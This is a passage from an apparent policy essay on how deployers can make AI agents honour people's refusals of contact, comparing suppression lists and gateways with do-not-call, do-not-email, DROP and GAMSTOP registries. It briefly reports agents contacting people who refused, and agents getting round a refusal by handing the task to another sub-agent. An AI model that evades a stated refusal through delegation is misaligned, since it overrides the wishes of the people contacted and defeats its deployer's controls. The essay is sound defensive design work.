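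According to Mowshowitz, the new version also lets users override the principle that OpenAI's models should control and communicate side effects, which used to be a root-level rule and is now a user-level one. He regrets the change but passes on Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. It may not matter much for the maintainer, because an email that the user asked for is the intended effect of the task rather than a side effect. A new root-level rule may help more in cases like the UK AI Security Institute's. It requires models to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless they are explicitly told otherwise.

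OpenAI concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Askell and colleagues likewise concede that Claude falls short of Anthropic's document. Alder cannot tell from MJ Rathbun's case or the Mythos 5 replay how often a model would respect a plain request to stop.

### Why a refusal is safer to obey than a request to act

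Obeying a stranger's request to be left alone is safer for an agent than obeying a request to act, which gives the stranger the use of its mailbox, its files and perhaps its user's money. An attacker usually has little to gain from an agent not sending someone a message.

Askell and colleagues reason this way in two related situations. If a user's message contains text supposedly from the company running the product, Claude should be wary of it when it would loosen Claude's restrictions, but can be less wary when it asks for more caution, since Claude would follow that request even if it came from the user. If Anthropic asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply, partly because doing nothing "is rarely going to be harmful". Neither passage is about strangers, so applying them to the maintainer is an inference, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

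There are exceptions. A rival could write to Alder posing as its best customer and ask it never to get in touch again. Someone who has stolen a user's card details could tell the user's agent not to contact the bank. A landlord who owes a tenant repairs could tell the tenant's agent to stop writing. A message that looks like a refusal may also contain a request to act, such as "to confirm my opt-out, send me everything you hold about me".

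Alder can handle most of these with a few limits. A refusal should cover only contact with the person who sends it, which rules out the thief, who can't refuse on the bank's behalf. It should come from the address it asks Alder to block, which makes the rival's trick harder, and a person at Alder can check suspicious entries. The software should record the refusal and ignore any other request in the same message. The landlord is a harder case, because the tenant has a right to demand repairs. But the landlord has refused only AI agents, so the tenant can still write to the landlord personally, which takes some time but doesn't affect their claim. Alder would need a similar exception for messages it must deliver, such as safety recalls, which a person could send.

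With these limits, obeying a refusal is much safer than obeying a request to act. The worst likely result is that a person has to send a message the agent would have sent.

The outbound check makes it safer still, because the maintainer's sentence never has to enter the context of an agent that can act. The model that recognises refusals can only propose a list entry, and the gateway needs only the identifiers. Alder can keep training or prompting its agents to disregard orders from strangers, and the maintainer's refusal will still apply.

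### Sub-agents and vendors

Alder's agent may divide its task and give the parts to other agents. It is then called an orchestrator, and the others are sub-agents. One sub-agent might search for bugs while another writes to maintainers.

Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude orchestrator counts as a principal for its Claude sub-agents, but whatever they send back is information, not instructions. The orchestrator can therefore instruct a sub-agent not to contact the maintainer, but if the maintainer refuses to deal with the sub-agent, the orchestrator only receives a report, which may be as vague as "no agreement reached with daybook". It could then give the job to another sub-agent. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's new Model Spec, its models should not get around prohibitions by delegating, but this helps only if the orchestrator knows about the prohibition. Alder can avoid relying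 on these reports by sending every sub-agent's incoming and outgoing messages through the same programs as everyone else's.

The gateway doesn't work when Alder hires a vendor whose agents have their own email accounts, because their messages don't pass through it. Alder therefore has to tell the vendor about the refusal when it assigns the task.

Agents mostly exchange such tasks and data through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, found that of 22 large technology and AI companies, 16 use MCP and five use A2A in their own products. Neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences, so a vendor's software has no standard place to check for a refusal.

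In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues also audited the choices companies offer users. They reviewed the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 of the companies (the other four had no such product) and counted 788 settings and actions. Only 14 of the 29 products where the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, and only six of 30 let them opt out of having people read their data. Companies stated the default for just 40% of the settings. The audit covers what companies document for people in the United States, and the researchers did not test whether the settings work.

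Kochar and colleagues study what users should be able to demand of agents that work for them or run on their devices. They do not consider the people those agents contact, and their taxonomy excludes settings for marketing messages, which are perhaps the closest thing to a refusal of contact. Applying their results to the maintainer is therefore an inference.

They did show that a preference can travel with a task. They built eight prototypes, using a general-purpose "meta" field that both protocols have. In it they put Global Privacy Control, a signal browsers use to tell websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. In the first prototype, a user asks for help with a five-day trip to Japan. The orchestrator sends the request to a search agent, which passes its results to an agent that writes the itinerary. The orchestrator attaches the user's preference to every message and tool call,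 so each agent that gets the data also gets the preference. The tool server then refuses to save the trip to the user's profile or log, and the user receives the same itinerary as before.

The fourth prototype shows that this method depends on the preference reaching each company that handles a request, and on that company choosing to honour it. An agent researches the iPhone 17 on the sites of eight technology publishers, and its requests pass through software run by the model provider. Publishers that honour the attached preference stop logging the requests. But the provider still records which publishers the agent contacted, in what order and with what questions, and its log is "basically unchanged".

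A vendor working for Alder could cause the same trouble. It might leave the maintainer alone while on Alder's job but keep her address and write to her for its next client. A signal attached to Alder's task can't prevent that, so Alder would need a contract that limits what the vendor may keep and reuse.

Refusals by third parties are also harder to attach to a task than users' preferences. A task normally has one user, whose preferences the orchestrator knows before the task starts. Thousands of people may have refused Alder's agents, and the orchestrator doesn't know which of them a vendor is about to contact. If it attaches the whole list, it gives the vendor the addresses of thousands of people who wanted less contact. The vendor could instead ask Alder's software about each recipient, which reveals fewer names but depends on the vendor asking. The best option is for the vendor's agents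 to return finished messages for Alder's gateway to send, because then a vendor that forgets to ask can't break the refusal. The drawback is that some vendors sell a service that includes sending the messages as well as writing them.

Tools can change after Alder has set all this up. In the third prototype, a user signs up for an assistant that can open files and search the web. Six months later, without asking the user, the platform adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. The prototype checks every use of a tool against a record of the kinds the user agreed to, and keeps new kinds switched off until the user approves them. Alder needs a similar safeguard, because an email tool added in an update could let its agents write to people without going through the gateway.

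MCP may eventually make this easier. Kochar and colleagues point to interceptors, which a working group is standardising. These control points can observe, filter or change the traffic between agents and tools. A suppression check in an interceptor would cover every tool that an agent reaches through MCP, but not a message that the agent types into a web page with an ordinary browser.

Rijo (2026) notes in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* that companies don't have to adopt any of this. Rijo also reports that Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the researchers, helped write the specification for Global Privacy Control, so it is unsurprising that the prototypes use it.

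People would find it hard to tell whether anyone was obeying even a good standard. Kochar and colleagues observe that users can inspect an agent that runs on their own machine, but have to trust the company if it runs in the cloud. The maintainer can't inspect either kind. She finds out that her refusal has failed when another message arrives, and if a vendor sent it for Alder without naming Alder, she can't tell that it came from a company she had already refused.

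## Why do do-not-call registries bind callers, and where do they fail?

Alder's suppression list has no effect on Birch and Cedar. Telephone sales in the United States once had the same problem, because a household that told one company to stop calling still got calls from others. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a single list that companies selling by phone have to check. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) lists 258,515,050 active registrations as of September 30, 2025.

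### One list for every seller

People register a phone number online or by calling a toll-free line from that number. The number stays on the list until its owner deletes it or the phone company gives it to someone else.

Sellers have more to do. The FTC describes the steps in its guidance for telemarketers:

1. The seller creates a profile with its name, address, contact person and tax number. It certifies, under penalty of law, that it will use the list only to prevent calls.
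2. It subscribes to the area codes it wants to call. The first five are free. Since October 1, 2026, each further one has cost $85 a year, up to $23,425 for the whole country, as Rijo (2026), in *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*, reports.
3. It downloads the registered numbers, without names or addresses. A small business can instead look up as many as ten numbers at a time.
4. At least every 31 days, it checks the list again and removes newly registered numbers from its own call lists.

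Sellers can't get around the list by never looking at it. They break the law if they make a sales call to any number in an area code, registered or not, without first subscribing to the list for that area code. This is probably easy to prove, because investigators can compare a company's phone records with its subscription.

When a seller hires a call centre, the call centre downloads the registry's list under the seller's account number, and the seller can see the date of the last download. Alder could not check on its vendor this way.

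Phone numbers suit a do-not-call list because they all have the same ten-digit format, most people have only one or two, and an exact comparison shows whether a number is listed. The list also reveals little, since a caller could dial every possible number anyway, whereas a list of email addresses would reveal far more.

About 9,400 to 12,100 organisations used the registry each year from 2021 to 2025. Without it, the owners of 258.5 million numbers would have to make about 2.6 trillion separate refusals to opt out of calls from 10,000 organisations.

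The design's main weakness is delay. A seller that downloaded the list on March 1 can still call from it on April 1, so someone who registers on March 2 may get a month of lawful sales calls. Alder's gateway avoids this delay because it checks at the moment of sending.

### The exemptions and the company list

The registry covers only sales calls. Political groups, charities, pollsters and companies with purely informational messages may call registered numbers, and so may most callers selling to a business. A company may also call its customers for 18 months after their last purchase, payment or delivery, and other people for three months after an inquiry. If someone has agreed in writing to a company's calls, the company may call them until they withdraw the agreement.

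The maintainer would get little help from it, even if Alder's agent phoned instead of emailing. Offering a free bug fix probably isn't selling.

Every seller must also keep its own list of people who have told it to stop calling, and must not call them even if they are customers or never joined the national registry. Telemarketers raising money for a charity have to honour these requests too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and shares enforcement with the FTC and the states, gives companies at most ten business days to comply and requires them to honour the request for five years. The request also covers a company's affiliates if the person would reasonably expect it to, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

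### The penalty and the safe harbour

Each unlawful call can cost the caller up to $53,088. The FTC normally raises this maximum with inflation every January, but eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* still lists the January 2025 figure. Another agency said it was keeping its 2025 levels because the government had made no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

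Consumers can also sue under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) for up to $500 per unlawful call, or three times as much if the caller knowingly broke the law. For do-not-call violations, they must have received more than one call within a year. These lawsuits matter because the FTC can pursue only a few companies, and consumers can sue the others.

A company that calls a registered number by mistake can avoid the FTC's penalties under a safe harbour. To qualify, it must have written procedures, train its staff in them, monitor and enforce compliance, keep its own do-not-call list, and have records showing that it checked the national registry within the last 31 days.

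I think this is the cleverest part of the design and would carry over well to AI agents. Alder's software will sometimes miss a refusal. Alder would have little reason to build the software if a rule punished every miss, and none if it excused every miss.

### Did unwanted calls fall?

Telemarketing calls fell a great deal for people whose callers obeyed the law. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cites a survey from the do-not-call registry's first year in which registered people reported a drop from about 30 calls a month to six. In a 2007 survey, 77% of registered people said the list had made a large difference. Both surveys rely on memory, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

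Complaints to the FTC give a more recent and less cheerful picture.

| Fiscal year | Robocalls | Live callers | All complaints, including those with no call type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,427,949 | 1,100,066 | 5,008,987 |
| 2022 | 1,844,210 | 889,891 | 3,054,237 |
| 2023 | 1,157,748 | 730,159 | 2,118,808 |
| 2024 | 1,099,229 | 764,138 | 2,085,410 |
| 2025 | 1,601,611 | 802,144 | 2,618,077 |

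A robocall is a call that uses an automatic dialler or an artificial or recorded voice. Robocalls that sell something are illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the number is on the registry. Most of the complaints therefore concern callers who were already breaking a stricter law, and adding more numbers to the registry wouldn't have stopped them.

Complaints about live callers are a better test of the registry, because the FTC accepts them only from people whose numbers are on it. In 2025 the FTC received about one such complaint for every 322 registered numbers. That suggests most legitimate sellers comply, although many people who get an unwanted call never report it.

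The complaint total was still 48% lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to the FTC. Robocall complaints were also well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). But people may also have given up complaining, and the calls haven't stopped. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, with losses of $2 billion. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) counts all robocalls, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders.

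Enforcement works much better against companies that regulators can identify and find. In 2020 the satellite broadcaster Dish Network agreed to pay $210 million over tens of millions of unlawful sales calls. That was only a few dollars a call, and Dish had the money and couldn't disappear. In contrast, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had fined robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

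### When a penalty deters

A caller who cares only about money will stop if

qF > g

where q is the chance that someone traces the call and penalises the caller, F is the penalty the caller would actually pay, and g is the caller's gain from the call after costs.

In an invented example, a window company calls from its own number and makes $100 in profit on one call in 200, so g is $0.50. A fraudster calls from false numbers and takes $200 from one person in 10,000, so g is $0.02.

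| | Window company | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per call (g) | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Chance of a penalty (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Penalty per call (F) | $5,000 | $53,088 |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $5 | about $0.005 |
| Does the penalty deter? | Yes | No |

The window company stops calling, even though its penalty is less than a tenth of the maximum. The fraudster faces the maximum penalty but keeps calling, because the expected penalty is half a cent and the gain is two cents.

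Raising the maximum wouldn't help much, because F is limited by what the caller owns. Suppose a fraudster makes 100 million calls and earns $2 million, but investigators can find only $100,000 to seize, or a tenth of a cent per call. Even if they were certain to catch the fraudster, the calls would still be profitable. To stop callers like this, someone has to block the calls, cut off the phone service or threaten prison.

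AI agents make the condition harder to meet because they lower the cost of calling. If a salesperson's time costs $0.60 per call and the average call brings in $0.50, nobody makes the call. If an AI agent can make it for $0.05, g becomes $0.45, and the law has to deter a call that used to be unprofitable.

### What caller-ID authentication changed

Caller ID originally showed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. A fraudster could display a bank's number or one that resembled the recipient's own. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that the FCC required large phone companies to adopt by mid-2021, makes this harder:

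1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the caller and the number.
2. It attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three grades. An A means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means only that the call entered the network through its equipment, as many foreign calls do.
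3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It can then label the call, block it or put it through.

This raises q, since investigators can start with the company that signed the call instead of tracing it back through one carrier after another. Robocall complaints fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025, while complaints about live callers fell by 27%, as one would expect if authentication helped. But phone companies also got better at blocking calls over the same period, and robocall complaints rose by 46% in 2025 with authentication in place.

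The signature verifies only the caller's number, so a fraudster can rent thousands of real numbers, use each one briefly and get a good grade for all of them. Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, and phone companies can sign calls carelessly. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The caller ID showed someone else's number, yet the phone company Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

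Regulators have since turned to the companies that supply numbers and connections. On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet phone providers will also need new certifications before they get such access (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These rules may work better than fining callers who have no assets to seize, because a provider can't stay in business without phone numbers.

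### When the caller is an AI agent

In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA. An AI agent therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile or home phone, and for a sales call the consent must be in writing. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act, so a judge could disagree, though a synthetic voice seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "artificial".

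This rule protects people more than any do-not-call list does, because silence counts as a refusal. The maintainer doesn't have to register anywhere or tell anyone to stop. If Cedar's agent phones her mobile without her consent, even the first call is illegal.

The rule has gaps that matter for agents. It mostly doesn't cover business landlines, so an agent can phone a restaurant to book a table even if the owner dislikes talking to software. It also doesn't cover email, or a person reading out a script that an agent wrote. Texts need consent only if the sender uses an automatic dialler, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in 2021, so a personal agent that texts one stranger at a time probably doesn't need consent.

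In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. That would help people who want to refuse AI agents but still take calls from humans, since a good synthetic voice is now hard to recognise.

Another proposal, submitted to the FCC by the conservative group Club for Growth, would weaken the protection by letting political callers use recorded or AI voices on mobiles without prior consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. The group argues that this would let campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Rouzer objects in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that people would get more unwanted calls and more deepfakes. The request was still pending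 on October 20, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

If the FCC grants it, voters will have to refuse each political group separately, because the national registry doesn't cover political calls.

### How far one "stop" reaches

People can withdraw their consent to a company's robocalls, but companies and regulators have argued for years about how much a single "stop" withdraws, such as whether a bank should also stop sending fraud alerts to a customer who replies "stop" to a payment reminder.

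In 2024 the FCC adopted a "revoke all" rule, under which refusing one kind of robocall would end every kind that needed consent. The FCC says banks asked for more time, and it delayed the rule first to April 2026 and then to January 31, 2027. Banks, utilities and consumer groups all wanted the rule changed because customers could unknowingly lose messages they needed.

The FCC replaced the rule before it applied. An order released on October 1, 2026, and effective November 25 lets a company treat "stop" as covering only the category of informational message that the customer answered. *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) gives the example of a customer who ends payment reminders but keeps fraud alerts. A "stop" in reply to a marketing message still ends all robocall marketing from that company.

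The order also ends companies' duty to honour a refusal made in any reasonable way. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that a company may now choose a method for refusing, disclose it clearly, and ignore refusals made any other way. The method can be a voice or keypad menu, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number.

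Under a rule like that, Alder could ignore "please hold off with the bots". The case for the rule is that companies had to pay staff to read unusual refusals, and some businesses complained that people worded theirs obscurely in order to sue. That argument is weaker for a company that runs AI agents, because software that can hold a conversation can also recognise when someone wants it to end.

The FCC is asking whether companies should have to offer a single way to refuse everything, whether a refusal should apply to affiliates and separate lines of business, and whether to shorten the ten-day limit. Banks, debt collectors and consumer advocates have jointly suggested seven business days. Replies are due by December 28, 2026.

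### The two lists and the four repeat contacts

Suppose the maintainer's phone number is on the national registry, she has told Alder to stop calling, and all three companies sell to consumers.

| Repeat contact by phone | Alder's company list | National registry |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's agent, later session | Stops it within ten business days | Stops sales calls within 31 days, unless she is a recent customer |
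| Another Alder instance | Same | Same |
| Birch's agent, same model | No effect | Stops sales calls within 31 days, unless she is Birch's customer |
| Cedar's agent, another model | No effect | Same, for Cedar |

All of this works only if companies obey the law or expect to be penalized for breaking it. If Cedar uses false numbers to hide its identity, its agent can keep calling people on either list.

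For companies that can be found, the registry works equally well for the last two contacts. The duty falls on the seller, so it doesn't matter which model, session or instance is involved. If Alder's agent forgets a refusal overnight and contacts the person again, Alder has still broken the rule, and it can claim the safe harbour only if it kept a list and had procedures for using it.

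## Could a do-not-contact registry be built for AI agents?

The Do Not Call Registry holds only phone numbers, but an agent can also send email, fill in forms and post on websites. Encouraged by the registry's early success, Congress told the FTC in December 2003 to plan a similar list for email and report any concerns. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) drew on interviews with 56 organisations and reports from three computer scientists. It recommended against a registry, at least until the email system could verify where a message came from.

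### Why the FTC advised against a do-not-email list

The FTC's main worry was that spammers would use the list to find people. Telemarketers didn't need a registry to find phone numbers, but email addresses had no directory. Spammers who guessed addresses sent most of their messages to ones that didn't exist, which triggered mail providers' filters. A list of recently confirmed addresses would have removed that obstacle. Verified addresses sold for as much as 50 cents each at the time, and a list of 300 million would have been worth $3 million even at one cent per address.

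Keeping the list secret would not have stopped spammers from using it to identify real addresses. In all ten designs that companies submitted, marketers could send in their mailing lists and get them back with the registered addresses removed. A spammer could do the same and compare the two versions, knowing that every removed address was real. The head of an email industry group saw no technical way around the problem: "you have to tell me who not to mail it to."

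The other big obstacle was that email didn't verify its senders. One internet provider collected 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million of them to anyone. It found enough evidence to sue or warn 91 senders, at an average of 133 hours of legal work each. Phone companies can trace callers much more easily because they need to know who placed a call to bill for it.

The FTC also considered two designs that would have kept individual addresses hidden. In one, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) could register the whole domain, but spammers already ignored mail providers' bans on unsolicited bulk email. In the other, marketers would send their messages to a forwarding service, which would drop those addressed to registered people and send the rest, without telling marketers which ones it had dropped. The FTC feared that spammers would disguise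 their messages as personal mail, and that routing all email through the service instead would create a single point of failure.

Even the idea of a registry attracted fraud. Before the report was finished, the FTC warned people not to give their addresses to any site calling itself the "National Do Not E-mail Registry", because no such registry existed.

### Which of the reasons still hold

Sender authentication, which the FTC promoted after rejecting the registry, has improved a great deal. Mail providers now routinely check whether a message came from the domain it claims, and since 2024 Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. If Alder's agents write from Alder's own domain, the maintainer can tell whom to complain about. But if a personal agent writes from its user's Gmail account, the check shows only that Google's servers sent the message.

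Keeping an email address secret matters less than it did, at least for people like the maintainer, whose address is in the public history of her code. An agent found Rob Pike's address that way. Data breaches have also put billions of addresses into circulation. Secrecy still matters for someone who has given an address only to family.

The FTC also thought the phone registry worked because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses, whereas most bulk emailers were not. The few large companies that host the popular consumer AI agents resemble the telemarketers because they have reputations to protect, but MJ Rathbun's anonymous deployer was more like the bulk emailers. A registry could probably reduce unwanted contact from the large companies' agents, as the phone registry did with telemarketing calls, but it would do little about agents run by people like Rathbun's deployer.

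### Two states built one anyway

Michigan and Utah opened email registries for children in 2005. The federal anti-spam law, CAN-SPAM, overrides most state laws on spam, but the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that it leaves room for state laws on fraud and computer crime. Both states made breaches of their registries a computer crime. In 2007, a federal judge declined to suspend Utah's registry.

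Parents register the addresses their children use, and schools can register whole domains. Senders of advertising for things that minors can't legally buy, such as alcohol, must check their mailing lists against the registry and stop writing to an address within 30 days of its registration. The sender's software scrambles the addresses before submitting them, and the registry returns the matches. Michigan charges 0.7 cents per address checked and Utah charges 0.5 cents. Violators risk fines, prosecution and private lawsuits.

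This is essentially the design the FTC had rejected a year earlier, and it leaks the same information. A sender that checks an address and gets a match learns that a child probably uses it.

### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on January 1, 2026. It covers data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them. A resident makes one request, and every registered broker has to act on it. DROP verifies that the person lives in California, and brokers must register every January and pay a fee that funds the system (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026).

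CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP converts what people enter into scrambled codes. Since August 1, brokers have had to download these codes, scramble their own records in the same way and compare the two. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* says they must do this at least every 45 days. A broker that finds a match must delete the person's data, and delete it again if it collects it later. If an identifier fits several people, the broker may keep the data but can't sell it. This is a sensible way to handle doubtful matches, because a mistake prevents a sale but doesn't delete a record someone wanted kept.

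Data brokers that fail to register or delete data face a penalty of $200 a day, according to Apostol (2026) in *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents*. The penalty applies separately to each ignored deletion request, so a broker that ignored 600,000 requests for one day could owe $120 million. California's privacy agency also pursues brokers outside the state. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests.

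Early results are good, though mostly reported by the brokers themselves. *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* (White) reports that about 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week of August. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 people had used DROP by November 24, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is at least 120 million deletions, which nobody could have obtained by writing to brokers one at a time.

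Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print* that the brokers report these deletions themselves. A broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data, backups and anything the person gave it directly. Independent audits, held every three years, don't start until 2028. A registry for agents would be easier for the public to check in one respect, because people know when they get an unwanted message but can't see when a broker fails to delete their data.

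### Britain's gambling exclusion

GAMSTOP lets people in Britain bar themselves from every licensed gambling site with one request. GAMSTOP reports that over 1% of the UK's adults have done so. It opened in April 2018, and online operators have had to take part since March 31, 2020, under a licence condition that Bradley quotes. The rule at first exempted some telephone and email betting. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, proposed narrowing the exemption in *Changes to multi-operator self-exclusion, notification of deaths by suicide and payment services*, and the newly covered businesses then had to connect to the register.

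To sign up for GAMSTOP, a person clicks a link sent to their email address, then gives their name, date of birth, and past and present postcodes and contact details, according to its privacy policy. A gambling company's software checks a customer by sending GAMSTOP a name, birth date, email address and postcode, as the MetaCPAN documentation for *Webservice::GAMSTOP* shows. The Gambling Commission warns in *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* that small differences in these details can let an excluded person gamble, so people have to report a new address or surname.

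Gambling operators connect to GAMSTOP because the regulator can suspend their licences if they don't. Three days after the 2020 deadline, it suspended two companies that had not connected, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. It didn't need to prove that either had harmed anyone. Gambling sites based abroad without a British licence don't consult GAMSTOP, and some advertise that they don't. Deploying an AI agent requires no licence, so a regulator would have nothing comparable to suspend.

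An agent registry would have one advantage over GAMSTOP, because the maintainer has every reason to keep her details accurate. Some people who exclude themselves through GAMSTOP later change their details to try to get around it.

### Proving who is refusing

If anyone could register any address, a prankster could block messages that a stranger wanted. The maintainer therefore has to prove that each identifier she registers is hers.

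| Identifier | Proof of control | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | She enters a code sent to the address | She abandons it, or the provider gives it to someone else |
| Phone number | She enters a code sent by text or voice call | The phone company reissues the number |
| Account name, such as dreyes | She signs in through the site or posts a code on her profile | She renames the account |
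| Project, such as daybook | She adds a code to a file that only maintainers can change | Someone else takes over the project |
| Domain | She publishes a code in the domain's public settings | She sells the domain |

She can now register d.reyes@university.example, the address missing from Alder's own list, without telling Alder. The registry should store each identifier as a separate entry. GAMSTOP has to combine several details to recognise a person, but an agent only needs to check whether the address it is about to use is on the list. With separate entries, looking up daybook doesn't reveal her phone number to the agent.

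Registering a whole domain needs more care because the owner decides for everyone who uses it, including people who want to hear from agents. Some supporters of a domain registry told the FTC that individuals should be able to override their provider's choice. That would be fairer, but the registry would then have to list individual addresses again, as exceptions.

### Why scrambling the list doesn't hide it

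Scrambling, or hashing, converts any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. If the registry published only hashes, Birch's software could hash an address and check whether the result was on the list.

Anyone with the hashed list can still test guesses by hashing them and looking for matches. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second, so it could hash every number within seconds. There are far more possible email addresses, but a spammer with a billion addresses from old data breaches can hash just those, see which are on the list, and learn which ones people still care about.

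A deliberately slow hash makes a brute-force search take longer. If each hash took a tenth of a second, a single processor would need about 32 years to try all 10 billion phone numbers, but a thousand processors would need only 12 days. The delay would also affect an honest deployer, who would need 28 hours of processor time to check a million contacts.

A Bloom filter makes the list much smaller, though no more secret. For 250 million entries at 10 bits each, it works like this:

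1. The registry starts with a row of 2.5 billion bits, all set to 0. That is about 313 megabytes, small enough for a laptop.
2. For each entry, seven different hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the registry sets those seven bits to 1.
3. To check an address, Birch's software computes its seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the address is definitely not on the list.
4. If all seven are 1, the address is probably on the list, and the software blocks the message.

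An unlisted address can match by accident, because other entries may have set all seven of its bits. After 250 million entries, about half the bits are 1, and the chance of an accidental match is

(1 − e^(−7/10))^7 ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8%. Of a million messages to people who never refused, the filter would wrongly block about 8,200. Doubling the size to 625 megabytes and using 14 hash functions would cut that to about 67. The filter never misses a listed address, which suits a refusal.

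But anyone who has the filter can test any address against it. If all 250 million entries were phone numbers, somebody who tried all 10 billion possible numbers would get about 330 million matches, and roughly three quarters of those would be actual entries. The registry also can't remove one entry by changing its bits back to 0, since other entries may share them. It has to rebuild the filter and send it out again. A new refusal also takes effect only when deployers download the next version.

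### Asking without revealing the question

The registry could instead keep the list itself and answer individual queries, as GAMSTOP does. A new refusal would take effect immediately, and the registry could cut off anyone who seems to be testing addresses in bulk. The load looks manageable. If 100 million agents each made 20 contacts a day, the registry would answer about 23,000 queries a second on average.

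However, the registry's operator would know whom everyone's agents were about to contact. For example, it would know that an employee's agent was about to write to a reporter, or that a company's agents had begun approaching a competitor's staff. Few governments or companies should have such a record, and hackers could steal it or a court could order its release.

Private set intersection avoids most of this. It lets two parties find out which entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. One version uses numbers that both sides can easily raise to a power, while neither can work out which power the other used:

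1. The registry converts each entry into a number h, raises it to a secret power a and publishes the results, hᵃ. Without a, nobody can test addresses against them.
2. Birch's software converts the maintainer's address into its own h, raises it to a random power b and sends hᵇ to the registry. To the registry, this looks like a random number.
3. The registry raises it to the power a and sends back hᵃᵇ.
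4. Birch's software undoes b, which leaves hᵃ, and looks for that on the published list.

The registry's operator can see that Birch looked someone up, but not whom. Birch finds out only whether that one address is on the list, and has to send a new query for each further address. At 32 bytes each, 250 million entries take up 8 gigabytes, which is easy for a company's server to hold but awkward for a phone.

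| Method | What a deployer can learn | What the registry learns | Delay before a refusal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Almost every phone number, and any email address it can guess | Nothing | Until the next download |
| Bloom filter | Much the same, with some false matches | Nothing | Until the next download |
| Central look-up | Only the addresses it asks about | Every intended contact | None |
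| Private set intersection | Only the addresses it asks about | How often each deployer asks | Until the next download |

None of these methods removes the leak the FTC identified, because Birch always learns whether the address it checked is on the list. A fee can make it less profitable to collect addresses this way. At Michigan's 0.7 cents per check, trying all 10 billion phone numbers would cost $70 million. A spammer who could sell confirmed email addresses for one cent each would lose money unless more than 70% of the addresses tested were on the list. But the same fee would cost the deployer of an ordinary agent making 20 contacts a day about $51 a year, which is a lot for a free app. The registry could give deployers who identify themselves a small number of free checks each day, much as the Do Not Call Registry provides the first five area codes for free.

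The forwarding service is also worth reconsidering. A program such as Meta's Sentinel could check the registry and block a message without telling the user why. Users might guess that the address was registered, but they couldn't easily test a million addresses this way. The FTC's concern about having to rebuild the whole email system doesn't apply, because email sent by humans would travel as before.

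### False and outdated entries

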